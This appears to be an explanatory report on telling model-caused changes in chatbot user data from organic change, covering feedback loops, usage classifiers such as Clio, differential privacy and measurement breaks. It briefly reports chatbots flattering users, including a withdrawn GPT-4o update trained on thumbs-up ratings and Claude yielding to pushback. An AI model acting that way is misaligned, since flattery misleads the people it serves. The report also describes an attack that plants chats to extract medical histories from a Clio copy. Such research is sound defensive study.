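# Telling model-caused changes in chatbot user data from organic change

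## How a chatbot changes the data it is trained on

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained first to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and then to hold a conversation. When developers train later models, they use records of what people asked the chatbot, how they followed up, and which answers they liked. These records change from month to month. The chatbot itself may cause part of the change, since people may ask different things of a model that answers them differently. Other changes would have happened whichever model the company served, and the records show only the combined effect.

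### What a provider collects

Most of the record consists of the user's first query, the reply, and the messages that follow. Follow-up messages can suggest whether a reply helped, because a user who rephrases the same question three times probably did not get what they wanted. Providers also ask for judgements directly. Users can rate a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Providers sometimes show two replies to the same query and ask the user to pick one, as Google does in AI Studio, its workbench for developers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgements, points out that the picked reply is only the better of the two, which may both be wrong.

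Much of this user data is never used for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from its products for individuals unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on data from business customers or developers who use its API. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic uses consumer chats if the user has agreed to it. If a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user had opted out, and Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The rated conversations therefore come only from users who choose to give feedback, and there is no particular reason to expect those users to resemble the rest.

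The data that do get through can shape the next model in several ways. A developer can train directly on the conversations or turn ratings into a reward signal, a score that steers training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users have been one of those signals. To use choices between two replies, developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict which reply people would pick, then use it to score responses. Lambert adds that some companies use such choices only to compare finished models. Users then influence which model the company releases, but the company doesn't train any model on their choices.

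Users' behaviour can also shape training indirectly, through research, without their own words becoming training text. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined how people push back when Claude gives them relationship advice, and found that Claude was more likely to give in and flatter them when they did (18% of conversations with pushback, 9% of those without). Anthropic's researchers then built artificial conversations around the same patterns of pushback and trained two new models on them.

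### The loop as two causal steps

The model-to-data effect is the change in what users type and how they rate replies when they are served one model rather than another. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating chatbots whose users adapt to them, formalizes this effect within a single conversation. The first prompt depends only on the user, while every later prompt also depends on the model's previous replies. Across conversations, the first prompt also depends on earlier replies. Someone who got a useful answer about a rash last week may start this week's conversation by asking about their marriage, while a different model's answer last week might have discouraged them from asking.

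In the second step, the changed data affects the next model. The data-to-model effect is the difference between the next model trained on the changed data and the one that training on unchanged data would have produced.

A feedback loop exists only if a model changes its user data and a later model is trained on the changed data. If a chatbot teaches the staff of a law firm to write longer and more detailed queries, but the firm's contract keeps its data out of training, the change doesn't reach the next model. If exam season fills the record with chemistry questions and the developer trains on them, the next model gets better at chemistry, but there is no loop because the previous model did not cause the questions. Theoretical work on such loops sometimes leaves out part of the model's effect on the data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) lets the model supply the answers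 in future training data but holds the distribution of inputs fixed, which is reasonable for tags on holiday photos but much less so for conversation.

Outsiders can say little about the size of the second step. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's published summaries of its training data, found that they generally describe the data only at a high level. Insiders also have trouble measuring it. After the training on artificial relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic (excessively agreeable) replies in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6 had. But many things change between model generations, and Anthropic declined to say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

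### One rise, five explanations

One change to explain is a rise in the share of queries that ask for personal advice. Several companies and researchers have seen something like it. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025 and described a rise in advice-seeking, but it published ranks and not shares, so the size of the rise is unknown. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured a related but different category, the share of turns in which the user treated ChatGPT as a companion. The average among its participants rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% in mid-2025.

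The model may invite users to write about personal matters. For example, a newer model might answer a question about a tenancy agreement and then ask how the user is coping with the move. Some users will answer, and each such exchange adds several personal messages if the analyst counts by message. Some of those users will also come back the next day and ask a personal question unprompted.

New users may have joined. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that programming was a much more common topic in January than in September, while society, culture and history were more common in September. They thought it likely that mainstream users had joined a platform where developers had been heavily represented. If newcomers ask for more personal advice than developers do, the average rises even though no one has changed their habits, which is called a composition effect.

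Existing users may have learned what the product is good for. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also offered this explanation, alongside the first, and did not try to separate the two. Independent evidence indicates that people's habits with chatbots change as they use them. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of many chat logs, measured how far each of a user's inputs lay from the ones just before it. The distance shrank as sessions accumulated, both for wording and for the kind of request. For wording, it became much smaller than in the same sessions put in random order. This suggests that users settle into routines, but it does not show whether they settle into asking for advice. Both this explanation and the first describe a behaviour effect, which is a change in the average that occurs because the same kinds of users act differently from before.

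A change in user data may reflect a change in the world. Copilot users talked more about relationships around Valentine's Day, and several school-related subjects declined in the summer months. When there are fewer homework questions in July, personal advice makes up a larger share of conversations even if people ask for as much of it as they did in May.

The measurement may also have changed. "Personal advice" has no clear boundary. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, as reported in Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, "practical guidance" made up 28.3% of chats, and conversations about relationships and personal reflections made up 1.9%. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of that study, told Marketplace (2025) that practical guidance includes workout routines and what to plant in the garden. Anthropic counted conversations in which people ask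 what they specifically should do in their personal lives, and found roughly 6% for Claude. A team that redefines its category halfway through the year can therefore create a large apparent trend. A change in which accounts are counted can do the same. The Copilot analysis, for example, leaves out enterprise accounts. If 40 of 1,000 conversations ask for advice, the share is 4%. If 200 work conversations then move to enterprise accounts, the analyst counts 40 in 800, or 5%, even though users are making the same requests as before.

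These explanations can be true at the same time, and comparing products does little to separate them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of two sets of chat logs, found that messages per conversation grew about 1.5 times over the study period in Bing Copilot but fell slightly in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A cause that affected all users alike would be unlikely to produce both results, but the two services had different users as well as different models, so either could explain the difference.

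### What "model-caused" means

A change in user data is model-caused to the extent that the actual data differ from what the same users would have produced in the same months under the older model. Statisticians call this second set of data a counterfactual because nobody ever observes it.

Say that a company replaces its old model in April, and that the share of queries asking for personal advice goes from 4% in March to 7% in September. (The numbers are invented.) Write $S_{\text{Sep}}(\text{new})$ for the share in September under the new model, and $S_{\text{Sep}}(\text{old})$ for the share that the September users would have produced had the company kept the old one all along. With the way of measuring held fixed, the observed change splits in two:

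$$S_{\text{Sep}}(\text{new}) - S_{\text{Mar}}(\text{old}) = [S_{\text{Sep}}(\text{new}) - S_{\text{Sep}}(\text{old})] + [S_{\text{Sep}}(\text{old}) - S_{\text{Mar}}(\text{old})]$$

The first bracket is the model-to-data effect. The second is organic change, which would have happened even if the model had stayed the same, and it includes the effects of new users, learning and events in the world. If the measurement also changed, that adds a third term, which is unrelated to users.

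A before-and-after comparison measures only the total change. Suppose the share rose from 4% to 7%. If it would have reached 6% anyway, the new model accounts for one of the three points. If it would have dropped to 3%, the new model accounts for four points, more than the whole observed rise. The share can also stay flat despite a model effect, if organic change cancels it.

Two cases are hard to classify. Learning counts as organic change only to the extent that users would have learned the same things from the old model. If the new model teaches them faster, the extra learning belongs in the first bracket of the equation above. The second case is a user who signed up because of the new model. Their arrival is not organic, since it would not have happened otherwise, but a comparison that holds the users fixed leaves it out. The equation is therefore exact only if the release neither attracted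 users nor drove any away. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of how predictive models alter the populations they make predictions about, describes a "sampling feedback loop" of this kind, in which some groups shrink from one round of training to the next and may disappear from the data. An analyst who wants to measure this effect has to count arrivals and departures separately.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison group can change the interpretation of results. In the experiment, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used models that adapted to them, based on earlier conversations or a questionnaire, and others used a model that did not adapt. Several aspects of how people dealt with the model changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated exposure rather than personalisation. If the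 researchers had studied only the personalised models and compared the first day with the fifth, they could easily have attributed the effects of repeated exposure to personalisation.

This report uses three terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. A confounder is a factor that influences the outcome and is also associated with the supposed cause. For example, if the keenest users switch to a new model first, and keen users ask more personal questions anyway, then keenness confounds any comparison between users of the new and old models. Randomisation removes this problem by assigning models by chance, so that each group has about the same share of keen users and a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the model, within sampling error. A cohort is a group of people who share a starting point and whom the analyst follows over time.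 A sign-up cohort consists of users who first tried a product in the same period, and a user's tenure is the time since their first visit.

Companies already run small randomised tests. Before launching a model, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at how they rate it, which replies they choose and how they use it. A test that ends early can miss slow effects, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

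A developer who sees more requests for personal advice, and high ratings for warm and agreeable answers to them, may conclude that users have come to want this. If its own model caused the change, training on those data strengthens the model's effect on users, while the developer believes it is serving their preferences. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that developers routinely make this mistake because they treat people's preferences as a source of truth that the model has not influenced. OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and whose training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings.

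A developer can also mistake a real need for an effect of its model. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were asking it because they could not reach or afford a professional. A developer that dismissed their questions as an artefact of its model's friendly tone would discard evidence of that need.

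## Classifying conversations without people reading them

An analyst has to count requests for personal advice before explaining a rise in them. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). That is too many for people to read, and most users would not want people reading their conversations. Providers therefore use a usage classifier, a language model that assigns conversations to categories. Anthropic's system derives the categories from the conversations themselves, while OpenAI's uses a list that researchers wrote in advance. This choice affects which changes an analyst can notice and which they can measure.

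### Clustering in Anthropic's Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a pipeline that turns a random sample of Claude conversations into a tree of topics that analysts can browse. The pipeline first extracts attributes of each conversation. Some, such as the number of turns, are simple counts. For others, such as what the user wanted, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku) writes a summary of at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.

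A second program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into k clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Anthropic keeps k secret because people who abuse Claude in bulk could use k to work out how much traffic they can send before that traffic forms its own cluster.

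Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum matters because one person could have 200 conversations about the same illness. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names and describes each remaining cluster. It receives 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the name reflects what sets the cluster apart. As a last check, a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Clio also groups the clusters under broader headings.

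Summarizing and clustering conversations loses detail. For example, one WildChat user wanted a caption for a clip on why small businesses should use video marketing. The summary changed video marketing to digital marketing, and the conversation ended up in a cluster on social media captions, under a top-level heading on digital marketing strategies.

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. But in both tests the researchers gave Clio the list of top-level topics, so the results are only weak evidence of how well it finds topics that nobody has listed. When Clio had to produce its own headings, most were sensible, but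 it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technology problems. Artificial conversations are probably also tidier than real ones.

The team also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. This could lead to undercounting requests for personal advice. If someone starts with a question about a lease and then talks about how anxious they are about moving, Clio may record only the lease.

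For the privacy audit, a model rated text from each stage on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies no one). About 10% of raw conversations and about 1.5% of summaries scored 1 or 2. Nearly all cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The sample was 5,000 conversations according to the paper's text, but 25,000 according to its table of runs. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

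### Fixed categories in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. They excluded several groups, including users who had opted out of training on their messages. Excluding the opted-out users is convenient for studying feedback loops, since most of their messages would not have been used to train a later model anyway.

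One language model strips personal details from the message. Another, GPT-5 mini, then labels it, and the researchers see only the labels. These record whether the message seems related to work, whether the user is asking for information, asking the chatbot to do something, or only expressing a view or feeling, and which of 24 kinds of request it is. The researchers combine the 24 kinds into seven topics. The classifier also receives up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" makes sense only if the classifier can tell that the user has just asked for, say, three things to do with teenagers.

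The study also related messages to occupations for a sample of about 130,000 users. The researchers did this in a clean room, a secure system that runs approved calculations on two parties' data without letting either see the other's records. A committee of six coauthors and the outside partner both had to approve each query, and the partner allowed only results with at least 100 users per cell. An occupation with fewer users would be merged into a broader category or suppressed. In a table that ranks seven work activities by occupation, construction workers have a rank for only one activity, and farming, fishing and forestry workers are missing.

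To validate the classifier, three annotators labelled 149 messages from WildChat by hand. Chatterji and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

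| Label | Model vs most common human label (95% interval) | Human vs human |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.83 (0.72–0.92) | 0.66 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) | 0.60 |
| Topic | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) | 0.47 |
| Quality of the interaction | 0.14 (0.01–0.27) | 0.20 |

On the first three labels, the model seems to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but the comparison favours the model. It was compared with the most common of three labels, which is less erratic than one person's label and so easier to match. The annotators also relied on a one-sentence summary of the earlier messages written by a language model, which may have made their labels more like the model's. WildChat users also differ from ChatGPT users. Tamkin and colleagues found that a large share of WildChat conversations asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

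When classifying messages by topic, the model labelled fewer as self-expression and more as practical guidance than the annotators did. Self-expression includes conversations about relationships and feelings, so a count of these conversations based on the model's labels is probably too low. The count can still show a trend if the model makes the same errors at the same rate every month.

The quality label is meant to capture whether the user was satisfied. It is close to useless for single messages but gives some information across many messages. Chatterji and colleagues compared it with about 60,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the interaction good as bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely.

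### Why tracking the mix of uses takes both

Fixed categories make months comparable. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and both figures come from putting the same question to the same classifier. Practical guidance stayed at about 29%, but the mix of uses within it could have changed. For example, workout plans could have replaced homework help without changing the total. A use that nobody foresaw may end up in "other" or in the closest category, even if the fit is poor.

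Clustering can reveal a use that no one would have thought to list as a category. Clio, for example, found a group of accounts that were all asking for search keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But clusters from separate runs are hard to compare. If an analyst runs Clio in March and again in September, the clusters will have different boundaries and names. A relationship-advice cluster may grow from 3% to 5% only because it now includes conversations that the first run put in another cluster. Even within one run, two clusters can cover the same behaviour.

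To work out how much of a change comes from a different mix of users or uses, an analyst needs categories that mean the same thing in both periods and include whatever is growing. The analyst can pool the conversations from both periods, cluster them once, and count each cluster by month. If a cluster is growing, the analyst can define it, add it to the fixed list, and have the classifier relabel the older conversations too, provided the company still has them.

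Suppose that after a release, self-expression rises from 4% to 6% of messages. Clustering those messages might show that most of the additional ones come from conversations that began with a question about a form or a lease, a pattern that the fixed list of categories doesn't capture. Because the clusters cover only messages sent after the release, the analyst then defines "practical question that turns personal" as a category and counts such conversations in earlier months too. If long-standing users rarely had them until the release, the new model becomes a more likely cause of the rise.

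### Leaks, and the price of a guarantee

Clio's privacy depends largely on language models following their instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this protection by attacking a local copy of Clio, which they ran on artificial medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who could plant chats in the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false answers. Checks by a language model missed major leaks.

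Anthropic acknowledged the risk and commented on how feasible such an attack would be. In August 2026 it also reported that outside testers had failed to re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those tests did not consider outsiders who plant conversations. The danger to actual users is uncertain, because Annamalai's team did not attack the live system and found fewer vulnerable chats when the dataset was large. Still, Clio's own audit looked for accidental leaks in ordinary traffic, so its clean result does not contradict the team's findings.

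Differential privacy replaces this kind of testing with a mathematical limit. The idea is that a published result should be almost as likely to come out the same way whether or not any one record is in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record, and any set $E$ of possible results,

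$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, adding someone's record can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. The usual way to provide this guarantee is to add random noise to counts, so a true count of 412 might be reported as 405 or 420.

Urania is a Google system that applies differential privacy to clustering. It embeds conversations much as Clio does, but finds the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes the cluster from the top keywords. This second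 model receives no conversations, so it cannot repeat one. Liu and colleagues prove that the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values used for the centres, the sizes and the keywords.

The descriptions are necessarily vaguer. The top keywords for conversations with people anxious about moving might be "housing", "contract" and "stress", whether the user or the chatbot brought up the anxiety. Noise can also push an empty cluster over the minimum size, and Urania then picks keywords at random and describes a use that does not exist. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study of image generation, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the summaries keep the detail an analyst needs.

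Cross-tabulation is also limited because, according to *SHIP* (2026), most earlier work on finding categories under differential privacy releases each attribute separately. If one table shows that half of all conversations come from new users, and another shows that 10% ask for personal advice, new users could account for all of the advice-seeking or none of it. Someone looking for a composition effect has to tell these cases apart.

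Minimum sizes can also distort the timing and size of a change. A habit that a new model creates will usually start with a few people, and Clio leaves it out until enough accounts share it. In some of the occupational charts in the ChatGPT study, cells with fewer than 100 users are shown as zero, so a group that grows from 99 users to 100 appears to have grown from zero.

### What outsiders can download

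OpenAI Signals is a public dataset that continues the ChatGPT study. OpenAI (2026) launched it in February 2026 and promised quarterly updates. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the figures now run from July 2024 to September 2026 and cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, but not enterprise accounts or Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Most are monthly shares of messages by topic, by whether the message concerns work, or by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing. Some also break use down by plan, age group, or typically masculine and feminine first names. The dataset also ranks countries and US states by messages per person. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, an analysis based on the data, goes further by following the age mix in 111 countries.

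OpenAI's data dictionary for the first version describes 16 files, which draw on 100,000 messages a month and use the same prompts as the 2025 study. It lists the privacy settings as $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1/N$, where $N$ is a number of messages. The guarantee covers a single message, so someone with many messages in the sample has weaker protection. If $N$ is 100,000, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 14 messages, before a sampling correction that lowers it. Noise of that size hardly matters for a topic with 24,000 messages but would make a count of 20 unreliable.

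Anthropic uses Clio to produce its Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on the work people do with Claude. The first edition, in February 2025, matched more than four million conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. It counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task, so its percentages are not comparable with those in Signals. Anthropic has since published new editions every few months, and added breakdowns by country and US state in September 2025. In the August 2026 pilot that Annamalai and colleagues describe, Anthropic also let some outside researchers run studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and published the resulting cluster summaries.

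To diagnose a feedback loop, an outsider would want each topic's share of conversations by month, model version and sign-up cohort. They could then follow people who joined in the same quarter from March to September, and compare people from that quarter who used different models in the same month. None of the 16 Signals files has a column for model version or sign-up cohort, although OpenAI knows when each user first used ChatGPT and the 2025 study includes charts by sign-up cohort. The closest substitute for model version in Signals is the user's plan. OpenAI suggests that the plan gives a sense of which models people use for work, but subscribers and free users differ in many ways besides the model they use.

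Even with the full table, an outsider could not tell whether a model caused a change in the data, because users partly choose their own models. The outsider would also need to know which users the company randomly assigned to a model, how those users rated the replies, and which of their conversations went into training.

Privacy noise is a minor problem for the basic table. With seven topics, eight cohorts and three models, 100,000 messages would give 168 cells averaging about 600 messages each, so an error of 14 messages would be tolerable. Personal advice is harder to measure because conversations about relationships and personal reflection make up only 1.9% of messages, or about 80 for each combination of cohort and model. A rise of a fifth would add 16 messages, barely more than the noise, so OpenAI would have to classify a larger sample to detect it.

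## When the measurement changes and the users do not

The recorded share of conversations in which users ask for personal advice can rise even when they ask for it as often as before. The provider may have replaced its classifier or changed which conversations it samples. Users may have taken their other work to a different product, or the provider may be counting automated scripts as users. Any of these can be mistaken for an effect of the model, especially if it happens near a release.

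### Correcting for classifier errors

Steady classifier errors can leave a trend intact, but a new classifier makes different errors, so the count can jump on the day of the switch. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real advice requests that the classifier labels as advice. Specificity (Sp) is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves out. If $\pi$ is the true share of advice requests, the observed share $p$ consists of the requests that the classifier finds plus the other conversations that it mislabels:

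$$p = \pi\,\text{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})$$

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, where it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose the classifier labels 10% of conversations as advice, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true share is then 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 59 ask for advice. The classifier correctly labels 53 of these and mislabels 47 others as advice, so nearly half of its advice labels are wrong. If the provider switches to a classifier with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 98%, the observed share drops from 10% to 7.2% even though users' behavior has not changed. Correcting for each classifier's error rates gives 5.9% in both cases.

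The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If an analyst estimated the specificity from 149 hand-labelled messages, the number in OpenAI's validation set, the 95% interval would run from about 91% to 99%. The corrected share could then range from under 2% to almost 10%. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point would require about 7,300 labelled messages that are not about advice.

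The correction also fails if the error rates change. For example, a new model might chat more warmly, and people with questions about a lease might begin to mention how they feel about moving. They still want an answer about the lease, so the true share of advice requests stays at 5.9%. But the classifier mistakes more of these messages for advice requests, and its specificity falls from 95% to 93%. The observed share rises to 11.9%, and an analyst who corrects it with the old error rates gets 8.1%. The analyst then reports that people ask for advice more often, when the model has only changed how they write.

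### When the classifier and the chatbot are related

Providers usually label conversations with their own models. OpenAI used GPT-5 mini for most of its labels. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) derived its measures by asking Claude questions about transcripts of conversations with Claude. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

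If a provider upgrades its classifier and chatbot together, the new classifier creates a break in the series on the release date. An analyst would look for a model effect on that date and could mistake the break for one.

The other danger is that the classifier shares the chatbot's tendencies. A classifier that reads whole conversations reads the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. If a new Claude model treats questions about leases as a cue to discuss stress, a classifier with similar training may respond to the same cue and label the conversation as personal, even if the user typed what they would have typed to the old model. Judgements of success are even more prone to this error, since Claude may rate a reply as helpful because it resembles the one it would have given. Randomly assigning users to models would make the two groups alike, but it wouldn't remove the error, because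 the classifier would still make different mistakes on each group's conversations.

A provider can find out how much this matters by having people label conversations with both models and estimating the classifier's error rates for each. It can also have another company's model label the same sample. It could also hide the chatbot's replies from the classifier, but this makes messages like "10 more" hard to label.

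### New rules for which conversations count

Before June 2026, each edition of the Economic Index drew on a seven-day sample. The March edition's sample covered 5 to 12 February, when students in some countries were on winter break. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, in November to 12% in February, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to the academic calendar and adds that new sign-ups brought more casual users. Part of the rise in personal use follows arithmetically from the fall in coursework. If the number of all other conversations had stayed the same, personal use would still have risen to 38%.

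A short sample can also land on an unusual week. In the June edition, Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Comparing a sample from that week with one from a week in May would have made interest in taxes appear to collapse.

Exclusion rules can create jumps and trends in the data. People have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in since April 2024, but logged-out users' messages appear in OpenAI's research data only from March 2025. Chatterji and colleagues dropped these messages from the whole series. If they had kept them, a new group of users would have seemed to arrive in March 2025, almost a year late. OpenAI also logged messages for sampling at a varying rate, so the team reweighted the sample to match total traffic. In the first version of Signals, OpenAI made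 a similar but minor adjustment, in which no message has a weight above 1.5.

Deleted conversations are harder to deal with. The ChatGPT study leaves them out, and if the researchers drew their sample at the end of the period, users had a year to delete conversations from the first month but only days for those from the last. If people are more likely to delete conversations about their marriage than conversations about spreadsheets, the early months will look less personal than they were, and the data will show a false rise in personal use.

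### Work that moves to another product

Technical Help, the ChatGPT category for programming, data analysis and calculation, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues think this may be because programming with language models grew very quickly outside ChatGPT, through code editors, autonomous tools such as Codex, and the API, which lets other software call the model.

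The number of technical messages rose, but their share fell because other uses grew faster. ChatGPT users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Multiplying by the shares gives roughly 54 million technical messages a day at the start and 131 million at the end. Programmers who moved to other tools may have held back the growth of Technical Help in ChatGPT, but the share alone can't show by how much. The category also includes mathematical calculation, which made up 3% of messages over the whole sample, compared with 4.2% for programming, and people have less reason to take their calculations to a coding tool.

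Anthropic's evidence for migration is better because it covers both the website and the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of tasks from computing and mathematical occupations rose by 14% in API traffic and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. Anthropic interprets this as coding moving from the website to the API, where its coding tool, Claude Code, had come to account for much of the traffic. But Claude Code splits a piece of work into several smaller API calls, which Anthropic's pipeline labels as distinct tasks, so some of the API increase may come from counting the same work several times. The figures also don't follow individual users, so new users with different habits could have produced some of the change on either platform. Whatever the cause, a smaller share of coding on Claude.ai means a larger share for everything else, including personal use.

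### Automated traffic

A script can send more messages in an hour than a person sends in a year. If people ask for advice in 4% of 1,000 conversations, and a script adds 100 conversations requesting product descriptions, the advice share falls to 3.6%. It returns to 4% when the provider bans the account and removes its conversations from the data. A script that tests how the chatbot responds to people in distress would raise the share instead.

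The ChatGPT study excludes banned accounts, which removes the scripts OpenAI caught but not those it tolerated or missed. Counting accounts instead of messages reduces the distortion, because a script that sends 10,000 requests from one account counts only once, but a script spread over 500 accounts still counts 500 times. Accounts are also only a rough stand-in for people, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge. One person may have several accounts, and OpenAI counts logged-out users by browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies counts as a new user.

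### What Anthropic changed in June 2026

In the June edition, Anthropic changed several parts of the measurement at once. It replaced the seven-day samples with continuous sampling of a slice of each day's conversations. It introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, such as an explanation, a report or a piece of code. It also regrouped its products, and now publishes monthly results for the API and for "Claude conversations", which combine ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out more independently. Anthropic describes further changes in an appendix. Some comparisons with earlier editions survive these changes better than others:

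| Measure | Earlier editions | June 2026 | Can the two be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, personal or coursework | Claude.ai, one week | Chat and Cowork, by month | The categories match, but the products and periods do not |
| Share of automated use | Claude.ai and API samples | Sessions of about 9,700 survey respondents | The definition matches, but the users do not |
| Coding in the API | Claude Code counted within the API | Charts show Claude Code and the API separately | Only after checking where Claude Code's traffic is counted |
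| Kind of output | Not measured | More than 30 kinds | There is no earlier figure |

Comparisons within the new data, such as weekdays with weekends, are unaffected. The first row of the table shows how comparisons across editions can mislead. In the June edition, about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If every day had the same traffic, that would average about 39% over a week, three points below the 42% of February. But if chat had stayed at 42% and only 15% of Cowork sessions were personal (an invented figure), Cowork could account for the whole difference by supplying one conversation in nine. Anthropic can check this by looking at one week of chat without Cowork, but an outsider who has only the combined monthly figures cannot.

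Monthly data can also shift because months have different numbers of weekend days, a problem that weekly samples mostly avoid. April 2026 had eight weekend days and May had ten, so personal use would rise from 39.0% to 39.8% even if the weekday and weekend rates stayed the same.

### Keeping a series comparable

A provider can check a new classifier against a reference set, a fixed collection of messages that people have labelled by hand. Running each version of the classifier on the same messages shows whether its error rates have changed. Because the messages never change, the set can't reveal errors on ways of writing that users picked up later. To find those errors, people have to label a fresh sample every few months, which means reading users' conversations, something the classifier was meant to make unnecessary. OpenAI avoided reading its own users' conversations by using WildChat,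 whose users had agreed to share theirs, but those users differ from ChatGPT's.

Running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations shows the effect of the switch without human readers. If the old one labels 5% of June's conversations as advice and the new one labels 7%, the two-point difference comes from the switch. Multiplying all the earlier figures by 7/5 to match the new classifier assumes that the two classifiers would have differed by the same ratio in every earlier month.

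Relabelling the old conversations, if the provider still has them, avoids that assumption. Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data, did the same with job advertisements when it improved the system that assigns them to occupations. According to Lightcast's *Changes to O*NET-SOC 2019 classification on US postings and profiles*, the company recoded all its historic data in April 2025 to keep the series consistent, and warned clients that the numbers for some occupations would shift.

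It also helps to keep the classifier's prompts fixed, as OpenAI did in the first version of Signals, but a newer model may produce different labels from the same prompt. The dataset has since reached version 3.0, according to the suggested citation in *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders are safer taking a whole series from one version than adding new months to an old file.

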